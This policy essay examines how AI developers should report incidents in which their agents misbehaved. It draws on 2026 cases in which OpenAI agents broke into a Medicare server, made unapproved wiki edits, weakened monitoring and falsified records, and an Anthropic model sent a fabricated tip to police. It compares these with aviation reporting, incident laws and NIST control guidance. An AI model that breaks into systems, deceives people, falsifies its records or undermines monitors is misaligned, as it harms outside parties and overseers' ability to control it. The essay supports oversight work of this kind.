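The wording may not have helped. OpenAI wrote about a "security vulnerability" and said one of its models had "identified a way" to make the server carry out instructions. It explained that the model had read program files and settings and created a small test file, and it offered a briefing. But an employee skimming the inbox could easily have mistaken the message for an ordinary tip about a weakness, when OpenAI's agent had already used that weakness to get in.

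Security researchers routinely send such tips when they find a flaw in someone else's software, and OpenAI has a procedure for this. A copy of its *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* describes a dedicated mailing list with restricted access and no strict timetable for publishing the flaw. Discretion makes sense when a company has only found a flaw, because it gives the software's owner time to fix it. OpenAI has not said whether its staff followed this procedure.

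OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, gave a similar explanation at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October. Asked why OpenAI had not gone straight to government ministers, he said staff had seen "a technical situation" and wanted to contact their technical counterparts, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. OpenAI's security team had handled the Medicare case, so calling an incident a security matter does not guarantee that the right people hear about it. Staff also have to recognise that their own agent was the intruder.

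### Reasons for waiting

Kwon's main reason for the delay was that OpenAI had wanted to "understand more of the facts" first, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. A mistaken warning wastes the recipient's time and may cause alarm, and a detailed one is easier to act on. But the recipient can start looking for the missing facts as soon as it knows something happened.

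The arithmetic usually favours an early warning. Suppose a mistaken notice costs the recipient $5,000 in staff time, and a genuine notice sent a month earlier prevents $200,000 of damage. By the formula for automatic stops, sending it is worthwhile once the chance that it is genuine exceeds

5,000 ÷ (5,000 + 200,000) ≈ 2.4%

The chance is usually far higher than that by the time a security team has documented a break-in. Kwon told the hearing that OpenAI had learned "it is better to inform even with partial information".

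American health regulators already expect hospitals to report data thefts without waiting for an investigation to finish. OSF Healthcare, a hospital group, agreed to pay $552,250 after it delayed reporting a theft until its forensic investigation was complete, according to Mondaq's *Delayed Notification Of Cyberattacks May Trigger HIPAA Breach Notification Rule*.

Legal caution is another possible reason for the delay. Anything OpenAI tells an affected organisation could become evidence against it, and the Australian government is considering whether the Medicare breach broke the law. Reuters reported claims that OpenAI's lawyers had discouraged an investigation of the wiki incident, but OpenAI called the claims false. No public evidence shows that lawyers delayed the Australian notice. Legal risk is a better reason for careful wording than for silence, because delay can make matters worse.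 Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said he was deeply disappointed that OpenAI had taken so long, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026).

A company may sometimes not know whom to contact, though this is more plausible for an old hobby website than for a national government. Even so, OpenAI could have left a message on DSEwiki, where the moderator was reading new pages every evening.

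### What the delay costs other people

For at least 29 days, OpenAI knew that Services Australia had an open flaw in a government server, but the agency did not. Kwon described the breach as "not super-sophisticated", so other intruders might have managed it too. He also agreed that Services Australia might never have discovered it without the e-mail. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent had accessed patients' records or credentials.

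The affected organisation may also lose its evidence. An executive at the security company Mitiga notes in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that organisations typically keep logs for 90 days. Services Australia confirmed the flaw on day 88, so if it kept its logs for only 90 days, it had two days to save the record of the break-in. OpenAI is reviewing tests that go back to November 2025, and some organisations affected by the older tests may have to rely entirely on OpenAI's account of what its agents did to them.

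The TechRadar article also describes an Anthropic model that sent a fabricated tip to police in Philadelphia on 18 July. The tip went undetected for 72 days. The danger was that police might waste time on it or suspect an innocent person. Looking for signs of an intruder would not have exposed it, because police expect tips from strangers. They might have established that the tip was wrong, but they probably would not have guessed that an AI model wrote it. A rule requiring prompt notice would have made no difference during those 72 days, because Anthropic did not yet know about the tip. A month before the tip came to light, Anthropic was still concentrating on break-ins during security tests, and a search for hacking could easily miss a message to the police.

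Outsiders have also had to do much of the searching. Fortune (2026) reported on 9 September that the Nightingale researchers had identified 12 more websites that OpenAI's agents appeared to have used. Volunteers were still finding others the next day, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). NDTV's *Ignored Orders, Concealed Mistakes* notes that OpenAI acknowledged some incidents only after others had reported them, including an intrusion into RubyGems, a public library of software packages.

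The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, investigated for itself. According to Bot Mutiny's *Wikimedia Says OpenAI Agents Edited Its Wikis* (2026), the foundation reported on 5 October that agents it believed were run by OpenAI had made unapproved edits, tried and failed to exploit a note-taking tool, and generated heavy traffic that "may have contributed" to a partial outage in May. It found no evidence that the agents had compromised its systems or data.

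Volunteers are better at finding incidents that leave public records. A wiki's edit history is public, so the Nightingale researchers could rebuild pages the moderator had deleted. Volunteers could not have found the Medicare breach in the same way because the government portal's logs are private. Only OpenAI and Services Australia had the records, and Services Australia had not noticed the breach.

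By the time of the hearing, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide. It may notify more, because it was still reviewing about 50 petabytes of data with the help of AI, at a cost of more than $500,000 a day.

### The framework OpenAI published

When OpenAI confirmed the wiki incident, it promised rules for reporting misalignment. It published them on 16 September as *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, along with reports on six incidents. Any employee can now flag a possible incident, and safety and alignment staff decide whether to investigate and publish it. They also have to assess whether the incident affected anyone outside the company. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* describes three tracks:

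| Track | Type of case | Target for publication |
|---|---|---|
| Ready for disclosure | Needs little further investigation | 6 business days |
| Minor investigation | Needs more technical review | 12 business days |
| Large investigation | Complex, and may require notice to third parties or a wider safety review | No fixed timetable |

A published report covers what happened, any harm, and how OpenAI discovered the behaviour. The company can publish before it has finished investigating or fixed the problem, and The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* presents this as a main purpose of the framework. OpenAI also plans to develop more objective criteria with other developers, outside researchers and regulators, and is working on ways to report incidents to the US government.

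The wiki incident would probably have become public sooner under the framework. One of the six reports describes much the same behaviour, in which models used a software repository as a message board. Employees can now disclose a case without waiting for a new model's system card, and a short deadline makes it harder to delay.

The framework is weaker for break-ins. OpenAI says the Hugging Face attack would have gone on the large-investigation track, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026). The Medicare breach would presumably have gone there too. The cases most likely to involve an outside victim therefore have no timetable. Having no timetable for publication is defensible, because announcing a flaw before the owner has fixed it helps attackers, but that is a poor reason to delay telling the owner.

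The framework is also voluntary, and OpenAI decides what to publish. The company had e-mailed Services Australia six days before the launch, but the Medicare breach was not among the six reports. OpenAI said the reports did not reflect the full range or severity of the incidents covered by the framework. There was a good reason to leave the breach out, since Services Australia had confirmed the flaw only the day before.

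### A way for outsiders to report

The German moderator knew about the agents 19 days before anyone visited from OpenAI's network. A report from the moderator could have shortened the episode, but OpenAI needed a suitable place to receive it. Under OpenAI's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy*, people can report flaws in OpenAI's own systems and submit an encrypted report of any security incident, a process that suits professionals. But the moderator of a hobby wiki had no flaw in OpenAI's systems to report, and OpenAI did not regard the wiki activity as a security incident.

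*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) lists seven dimensions of an incident reporting system, including who submits reports. For the wiki, those submitting reports should have included people with no connection to OpenAI and no training in security.

A better channel would have a plain title, such as "Report something our agent may have done to you". It would ask for the website's address, the times of the activity, the network addresses involved and an example. The company would compare these details with its records of where its agents had connected. Outsiders cannot reliably trace the activity to a company themselves, because anyone can use the name "OpenAIResearcher", and about 98.5% of the wiki edits came from addresses belonging to Microsoft's Azure cloud service, which many other companies use. If the records matched, an employee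 with the authority to stop the agent would do so and reply to the person who reported it.

Most reports would probably be mistaken, because the internet is full of automated traffic from other sources. Suppose 1,000 reports arrive in a week and ten are genuine. If the company's connection records are complete, software could discard most of the mistaken ones within minutes and leave perhaps 50 for people to read. Whoever sent the other 950 should still get a reply saying that the company found no match, so they can look elsewhere. The channel also needs staff at weekends, because an agent that makes thousands of edits a week could otherwise continue until Monday.

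A channel for outsiders to contact the company works only if they notice something wrong. Services Australia and the Philadelphia police had not noticed anything, so the company also needs a way to contact affected outsiders.

### Named contacts and early notice

A company that tests agents on the open internet can prepare a list of contacts before anything goes wrong. For governments, the list should include a 24-hour contact at the national cybersecurity agency. The company should call as well as write, and keep trying until someone accepts responsibility for the case. If a small website has no visible owner, the company can ask the site's hosting provider to pass on a message.

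Organisations can help by publishing a contact address and making sure someone reads the messages sent to it. The Mitiga executive recommends that companies write notification terms into their contracts with suppliers of AI agents. That would help the suppliers' customers, but not organisations like DSEwiki, which had no contract with OpenAI. Recipients also need a rule for escalating the notifications they receive. Australia's national cybersecurity coordinator, its AI Safety Institute and the Prime Minister's office did not hear about the e-mail until nine days after it arrived.

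The first notice can be short. It should identify the affected system, give the time of the access and the network addresses the agent used, and describe any flaw the agent exploited and anything it took or left behind. The company should also say what it does not yet know, when it will write again, and whether the agent is still running. It should ask the recipient to preserve its logs immediately.

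Kwon told the hearing that OpenAI now notifies affected parties even if it does not fully understand what happened. The previous week, it had alerted the state government of New South Wales to another hack within 48 hours. That is much faster than 84 days, but the new policy is only part of the reason. OpenAI now also monitors its training models in real time, whereas it found the June breach by searching old records. Two days is still a long time to leave a known flaw open.

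A company can warn an affected organisation early without publicising the incident right away, which lets the owner close the flaw first. The released messages show that government staff in Canberra worried that OpenAI would announce the Medicare breach before they were ready. But the company should agree on a publication date when it gives the private warning, because private notices reach only the organisations it already knows about. Wikimedia was able to search its sites to see whether they had been "similarly affected" only because the other incidents were public.

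## Reporting rules for AI incidents, and the aviation model

American airlines had no dependable way to warn one another of hazards until a crash in 1974 led the US government to create one.

### A warning that did not reach TWA

On 1 December 1974, Trans World Airlines flight 514 was descending through cloud towards Dulles Airport, near Washington. The crew went down to 1,800 feet before reaching the part of the approach where that was the minimum altitude, and the Boeing 727 hit a mountain top 25 nautical miles from the airport, killing all 92 people on board. The official accident report, the NTSB's *Trans World Airlines, Inc., Boeing 727-231, Berryville, Virginia, December 1, 1974* (1975), gives the crew's decision to descend as the probable cause. According to CALLBACK's *ASRS Celebrates Its 20th Birthday* (1996), the approach chart showed the altitude limits poorly, and the crew had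 to interpret confusing air traffic terms.

Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same accident at the same place. The pilots used United's new anonymous safety reporting programme to report that the chart was ambiguous, and United warned its other pilots. CALLBACK writes that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, also heard about it. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* instead describes the warning as "shared within company only". On either account, nobody had an accepted way to get the news quickly to every airline that flew into Dulles.

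The crew noticed, understood and reported the hazard, and their own company acted on the report. The warning failed to reach the people who most needed it only because they worked for a competitor.

### A neutral recipient

In May 1975 the FAA announced a confidential reporting programme. Because the FAA penalises pilots who break its rules, pilots have good reason not to tell it about their mistakes. It therefore asked NASA to receive and analyse the reports. In a passage quoted by NASA, the FAA reasoned that this would protect reporters' anonymity and so "increase the flow of information". The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened in April 1976. NASA runs it, and the FAA pays for it and grants reporters protection from penalties.

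The protection has limits. The FAA may still find that a pilot broke a rule, but it will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence if:

- the violation was inadvertent, and involved no crime, accident or lack of competence;
- the FAA has not found the pilot in violation in the previous five years; and
- the pilot sent NASA a written report within ten days of the violation, or of the date when the pilot "became aware or should have been aware" of it.

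Two analysts read each report within five working days and may call the reporter with questions. They then remove all identifying details, return the part of the form with the reporter's name as proof of filing, and eventually destroy the original. CALLBACK, the system's own newsletter, claimed in 1996 that NASA had handled more than 338,000 reports without breaching anyone's confidentiality.

When a report describes a hazard, NASA alerts an organisation that can fix it, because NASA itself cannot redraw a chart or close a taxiway. After one such alert in 2023, Los Angeles airport agreed to enlarge a painted X on a stretch of pavement and move it closer to the runway edge, so that pilots would not mistake the area for a taxiway. NASA also publishes reports in a public database and retells instructive ones in its newsletter, so a pilot at one airline can learn from an incident at another.

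### What voluntary reports cannot show

By the end of 2023 NASA had received 2,068,784 reports and issued 7,436 alerts, about one for every 278 reports. These figures are a poor measure of how dangerous flying is. Reports fell 39%, from 107,879 in 2019 to 65,656 in 2020, but this isn't evidence that pilots became more careful, because the pandemic had grounded much of the world's air traffic. The reference article *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)* cautions against statistical claims based only on report counts. The protection from penalties also skews the sample, since a pilot who may have broken a rule has more reason to write than one who only saw something worrying.

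A crew that flies too low without realising it will not report it, so airlines need flight recorders and someone to read them. Voluntary reports are also a poor remedy when managers know about a hazard and don't fix it. NASA (2021) says the reporting system is not meant to be a whistleblowing system or a means of enforcement.

Reports would also be harder to keep confidential in AI than in aviation, because there are only a handful of AI developers, compared with many airlines and thousands of pilots. Readers could easily identify the developer from an account of agents breaking into a company that hosts AI models, even if the report left out its name. A neutral recipient could still protect the identity of the employee who reported the incident, even if it couldn't protect the employer's.

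### Who must tell whom

NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of workshop slides from the US standards agency, distinguishes information sharing from incident reporting. Information sharing is a continuous exchange among developers, researchers and governments so that all of them can learn. Incident reporting is a formal notice to a designated authority. ASRS mainly does information sharing, while the new AI laws mainly require incident reporting.

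The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, sets separate reporting duties for "high-risk" systems and for the most capable general-purpose models. A voluntary code of practice gives reporting deadlines for the general-purpose models. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act cover developers of the most advanced models. In Congress, Senate bill S. 5601 would cover large Pentagon suppliers, and Representative Nathaniel Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act would apply more widely.

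| Rule | Who must tell whom | About what | By when | In force in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Provider tells a national market surveillance authority | Serious incidents | 15 days from awareness; 10 for a death; 2 for the most widespread harm or critical infrastructure | No: from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | Provider tells the EU's AI Office | Serious incidents and possible fixes | "Without undue delay" | Yes |
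| EU code of practice | Signatory tells the AI Office | The same, with named categories | First report in 2, 5, 10 or 15 days from awareness, depending on the harm | Yes, but voluntary |
| California SB 53 | Developer tells the Office of Emergency Services | Critical safety incidents | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if death or serious injury is imminent | Yes |
| New York RAISE Act | Large developer tells the state | Critical safety incidents | 72 hours from learning of one | No: from 1 January 2027 |
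| S. 5601 | Large AI contractor tells the Defense Department | Acute national security risks | 72 hours | No: a bill |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Developer tells the Commerce Department | Dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents | 7 days from discovery | No: a bill |

If a company's AI agent breaks into another organisation's server, none of the deadlines in the table requires the company to tell that organisation. Other laws, such as those on personal data, may require it.

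California comes closest to the aviation model. Its Office of Emergency Services accepts reports from developers and the public, keeps them confidential, and must publish an anonymised summary every year from 2027. But a yearly summary can't replace an alert, because it may come too late. TWA's pilots could still have flown into the mountain if United's warning had been shared only in a yearly summary.

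### Human oversight in the EU AI Act

The AI Act also regulates human oversight. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can understand their limits, notice when something is wrong, resist automation bias, and override or stop them. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Both duties would have helped the engineer in the contracts example, who could understand the problem but lacked permission to act.

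They would probably not apply to her company, though. *Regulating AI Agents* explains that most agents count as AI systems under the Act but are not necessarily high-risk. An agent is high-risk if it is part of certain regulated products or is intended for use in one of eight listed areas, such as education or the administration of justice. An agent that tidies a file store meets neither condition. *Regulating AI Agents* also argues that the Act assumes a system with clear boundaries and fairly stable risks, whereas an agent can change what it does over a long series of actions. It warns that splitting enforcement between national authorities and the AI Office could delay intervention.

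Because of the postponement, even agents classed as high-risk will not have to meet these duties until the end of 2027 at the earliest.

### Would the laws have covered the 2026 incidents?

Most of the harm in the 2026 cases was far less severe than what these laws define as serious. In the EU, a serious incident involves death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The code of practice adds serious breaches of a model's own cybersecurity, including a model copying itself to an outside system. Seventeen thousand posts on a hobby wiki do not fit easily into any of these categories.

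The AI Act also excludes research, testing and development done before a model reaches the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were supposed to be in a closed test but ended up in the real world, so a lawyer could argue either that the exclusion applies or that it doesn't.

SB 53 defines four kinds of critical safety incident. Two require death or bodily injury, one from stolen or altered model weights and the other from loss of control of a model. The third is harm from a catastrophe, which the law defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The fourth requires no injury and covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

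Only the last could plausibly have applied to the Hugging Face attack, and the best evidence that it did would be the agents' falsified records. OpenAI could still have argued that the falsified passages were small and that the agents were not trying to deceive their developer. The Medicare breach would almost certainly not have qualified.

The 72-hour reporting deadline in Senate bill S. 5601 would apply to only some incidents caused by AI agents. Senators Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand introduced the bill on 29 September as the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act, and it went to the Armed Services Committee, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* (2026). It would cover companies that have at least $100 million in Pentagon AI contracts and have either spent $1 billion on AI research in three years or use a model from a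 company that has. The bill mainly addresses what people might do to a model, such as stealing or sabotaging it. If an agent broke into someone else's system, the 72 hours would start only if the agent posed an acute risk to national security.

Moran's bill fits the 2026 cases better. The incidents it lists include a model trying to evade human oversight or resist shutdown, according to Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*. A company could send a short first report and add details later, so it could not use missing details as an excuse to wait. The Commerce Department would decide which models are powerful enough for the law to cover.

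Other proposals are further from completion. The Frontier Act, introduced in July, would require incident reports and independent evaluation, according to *How GCs Can Assess The Risks Of Emerging AI Laws* (Benedetto and Lewis, 2026). Senate leaders have also discussed a broader law that would stop states from enforcing their own rules on certain AI risks. In September, Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) reported that this law was unlikely to pass, partly because President Trump had suggested he would not sign new rules. If it passed, its effect on reporting would depend on whether the federal requirements were stronger than the state requirements they replaced.

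### Ten practices for testing agents

On 16 October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA), and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published voluntary guidance that directly addresses agents misbehaving in training and tests. The guidance calls AI "super intelligence", or SI, because a US executive order told agencies to use that term, according to ExecutiveGov.

The guidance's most useful contribution may be its definition of a control incident, which occurs when one or more agents take significant "uninstructed" actions that compromise the limits an operator has set on the task, or the measures that keep people in charge. A near miss is an event that did not become an incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. The National Law Review's summary of the guidance distinguishes control incidents, in which the AI system is the source of the incident,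 from cybersecurity incidents, in which the computer system is the target.

This would have settled the argument over whether the German wiki incident was a research question, because the agents had taken thousands of actions that nobody had asked for on someone else's website. A near miss would be a case where someone finds that a test machine that should be offline is connected to the internet, before an agent uses the connection.

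The definition excludes actions that an outsider provokes. If hidden text on a web page tricks an agent into deleting files, the guidance treats the deletion as instructed. That makes sense for research into why agents misbehave, but the overseer has to stop the deletions just as quickly either way, and may not know at first whether an outsider provoked them.

The ten practices follow an incident from preparation to public disclosure:

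| Practice | What it involves |
|---|---|
| 1. Technical controls | Give agents only the access they need, through a monitored gateway |
| 2. Staff readiness | Run drills, score severity, accept reports from outside, and assess the risks before a run starts |
| 3. Monitoring | Define what each agent may do, and watch its reasoning, software, machines and network |
| 4. Secure monitors | Attack the monitors to test them, and keep agents away from them and their logs |
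| 5. Evidence | Keep models, logs and rejected actions, and have people check the main facts |
| 6. Shutdown | Stop the affected agents automatically, pause similar ones, and revoke their credentials |
| 7. Recovery | Check that every safeguard works before restarting |
| 8. Affected parties | Notify everyone whose systems the agents compromised, including those that were only a route to the target |
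| 9. Government | Make any report the law requires, then share control incidents and near misses voluntarily |
| 10. The public | Publish details where appropriate |

Two of these practices are especially relevant to what went wrong at OpenAI in July. Under the seventh, a company should replay the incident to see whether its improved controls would have caught it, and record why it decided to restart and what risk it accepted. OpenAI's rebuilt package store would have had trouble passing that check, since agents were back on the internet a day after the tests resumed. Under the second, senior leaders should be satisfied with the risks before a run starts or resumes. This makes someone responsible for the decision, though leaders who want the results may be easily satisfied.

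The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that the guidance also calls for a shutdown policy for times when monitors fail or someone tampers with them. This makes a monitor's failure a reason to stop, whereas most companies would treat it as a technical fault to repair while work continues. Stopping need not take much time. If a monitor works 99.9% of the time, stopping whenever it fails loses about nine hours a year. The loss is greater if a long training run takes hours to restart after each brief outage, so a company could reasonably allow a few minutes' grace for outages, but not for tampering. Four days after the guidance appeared, OpenAI disclosed the two cases in which agents had weakened its monitoring. Nothing had stopped the agents automatically in either case.

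Under the guidance, companies should report near misses to two government bodies, NIST's centre for AI standards and a security centre at the NSA. These reports should focus on what the agent did without permission and why, which other developers could learn from, rather than only on which system it got into.

Unlike the aviation model, the guidance offers no protection from penalties in return for a near-miss report, and the recipients may not be neutral. NIST is part of the Commerce Department, which the Senate proposal would allow to demand proof that developers are taking reasonable care and to send in auditors. The FAA had NASA collect its reports because people are reluctant to confide in an agency that might punish them. Congress could still choose a separate recipient or bar the department from using near-miss reports in enforcement.

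Lawyers may also hold information back. In its National Law Review article, the law firm Epstein Becker Green notes that the guidance does not address legal privilege, the rule that keeps some communications with lawyers out of court. The firm advises companies to run investigations under a lawyer's direction where appropriate, to preserve that protection. A company that follows this advice will hesitate to send a transcript to an affected website, even though the guidance asks it to.

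The tenth practice is for companies to publish "as early as feasible", in The Vanguard USA's paraphrase, with no set number of days. NIST plans further guidance on incidents involving autonomous agents and on record-keeping, but its road map has no deadlines either, according to MeriTalk.

### What the practices leave to affected outsiders

Writing in TechRadar, the Mitiga executive who warned about 90-day logs praises the guidance as a first joint attempt but objects that it addresses the wrong readers. The guidance is aimed mainly at organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, though it may also apply to those that deploy them. He writes that four developers disclosed about 30 cases of unauthorised actions between July and October, but by his own count there were probably more than 80. About half of the incidents reached an outside party, and none of those parties was training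 or evaluating an agent at the time.

The complaint is partly unfair, since under the eighth practice developers should notify anyone whose systems their agents compromised. His more specific points are stronger. Under the guidance, a developer should revoke the stolen credentials that are "under the organization's control", which leaves the affected organisation to find and cancel its own. The guidance's list of layers to monitor also omits identity, meaning the accounts and permissions an agent uses to act on other people's systems. The logs of those accounts are valuable because the agent does not write them, and the affected organisation may be the only one that has them.

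He therefore recommends that organisations store these logs where agents cannot alter them, and check an agent's account of what it did. After an intrusion, they should also look for anything the agent left behind, such as a new app with access to company data or notes for other agents. His company sells security services and could profit from this advice, but the gap it addresses is real. The moderator in Germany could not have followed any of it, and would have needed a short public guide for ordinary website owners on whom to contact and what to save, which nobody has yet issued.

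### When management already knows

In some of the 2026 cases, people with the authority to act already had the relevant information, although incident rules are based on the assumption that a lack of information is the main obstacle. OpenAI's executives reportedly decided to keep the tests moving after two employees e-mailed them with worries about poor monitoring, and another internal report would have gone to the same executives.

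California's SB 53 forbids AI developers from retaliating against certain employees who report a violation of SB 53 or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. These employees may report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, update the employee who made the report every month, and inform officers and directors of the reports every quarter. The monthly update is sensible because the employee can learn whether the company is acting on the report while there is still time to go to the authorities.

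The protection covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who looks after a package store and notices agents leaving each other messages might not qualify. The danger must also be catastrophic, and in May the message board looked like an oddity. Other laws might protect the engineer, but someone deciding whether to risk a career wants a simple answer about whether they are protected. The three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed around the start of October say their former colleagues are now afraid to speak. Whatever the reasons for the dismissals, staff will make few reports if they do not trust the law to protect them.

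A channel for employees also depends on someone noticing a problem and judging it serious enough to report. Embedded evaluators could help with both. These are outside experts who work inside a company for long periods, with continuing access to its systems and staff. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed them in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* and committed his company to accepting them. OpenAI's Sam Altman said his company would do the same.

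Having an evaluator already in place would differ considerably from METR's six days at OpenAI. On 27 June, that evaluator could have read the alert, seen the advice to let the test continue, and asked for the reasons that day. By August, a newly arrived evaluator could only reconstruct the decision, and METR's agreement with OpenAI excluded questions about staff conduct. An evaluator also does not depend on the people who made the decision for promotion, although an evaluation organisation may well want to be invited back.

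An evaluator can be present at a company without having any authority there. If managers carry on despite the evaluator's objection, it matters whether the evaluator may tell a regulator without the company's permission, and whether the company can end the arrangement in response. Under a voluntary agreement, the company decides both. In a September letter to the Senate, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups argued that such commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to", and asked for mandatory, independent audits. Illinois has passed the first state requirement for annual independent audits of the most advanced models, according to Mondaq's *AI* (2026).

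Annual audits suit slow problems better than fast ones. An incident at a random point in the year happens, on average, six months before the next audit, and the auditor then has to find it among millions of records. An auditor can, however, test on any day of the year whether the monitors work and whether staff answer alerts.

A bill from Representative Josh Gottheimer would require developers to give the NSA access to powerful models for review before release. Gottheimer argues that outside testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace the government, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. Such a review might find a dangerous ability, but the break-ins at Hugging Face and Services Australia happened during development, possibly months before a reviewer would have seen the model.

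Employees and evaluators may lack the power to stop a run, but they can take the warning to a second recipient. In an emergency, this helps only if the recipient is a regulator with someone on duty and the legal power to order a pause. The EU's AI Office can restrict models on the market, and California can seek a fine of up to $1 million for a violation, but neither power is much use for stopping agents that are breaking into a server overnight.

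### Deadlines that start with awareness

Every fixed deadline for incidents in the table runs from the moment a company discovers an incident or becomes aware of it, or would need such a moment to have any practical effect. That is fair in one respect, since nobody can report what they do not know. But the time between an incident and the report has two parts:

time to report = time to awareness + time from awareness to report

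The law limits only the time between discovering an incident and reporting it. OpenAI took 84 days to notify Services Australia, and its security team had documented the breach at least 29 days before the e-mail. A 72-hour limit on telling the agency would have saved at least 26 days, but it would not have shortened the weeks in which nobody at OpenAI had looked. In Anthropic's January case, the log recorded eight attempts by the agent to give up, but nobody read it until August, so even a one-hour deadline would not have started until then.

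Awareness deadlines are still worth having because they keep companies from waiting for the full facts, a more convenient date or enough examples to fill a report. They help most with companies that search well for incidents but then hesitate to report them.

Reporting rules can give a company a reason not to look for incidents. Suppose it costs a company $1 million in legal work and lost business to report an incident it has found, and $3 million if somebody else exposes the incident first. A company that looks, finds and reports pays $1 million. One that does not look pays $3 million multiplied by the chance of exposure. If that chance is below one in three, not looking is cheaper, even before counting the cost of the search. Edits to a public wiki are quite likely to come to light, but a break-in recorded only in two sets of private logs is less so. A company that thinks only of its own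 costs will therefore search least for the incidents that outsiders most depend on it to find.

A penalty for failing to look gives companies more reason to search. If the regulator adds a $10 million fine when it finds that a company should have known, the cost of exposure rises to $13 million, and searching is worth the expense once the chance of exposure exceeds about 8%.

Under the FAA's ten-day condition, the period can start when a pilot should have been aware of a violation, and an AI law could start its reporting period the same way. It would be harder to decide what a company should have known, and the voluntary practices may carry some weight there. Epstein Becker Green expects them to become the benchmark for judging whether a company acted reasonably. A company that monitors its network as the third practice suggests will see traffic from a supposedly offline machine within minutes.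 A regulator could then say that the reporting period for Anthropic's January case began in January. Courts would have more trouble with an attack that looks like permitted work for 1,800 steps, and a strict standard would punish companies for missing such attacks when nobody yet detects them well.

The law should also specify whose awareness starts the reporting deadline. A team at OpenAI saw unauthorised messages in late May, responders saw them in June, and the leaders of the July response had not heard about either sighting. If the deadline starts only when senior staff know, a company can gain time by keeping bad news from them. If it starts when any employee first recognises a reportable event, the company loses that advantage and has a strong reason to teach all its staff how to recognise one.

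Another approach is to set some deadlines by the calendar. SB 53 requires large developers to send California a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. S. 5601 would make contractors recertify their security information at least every 90 days. Neither requirement is quite suited to an agent that has strayed onto a third party's website. It would be better to make companies report each quarter how many runs their agents made, how many of those a monitor read, which old logs they searched and what they found. Companies would have to file the report even if they had found nothing, and state in it if they had not looked.
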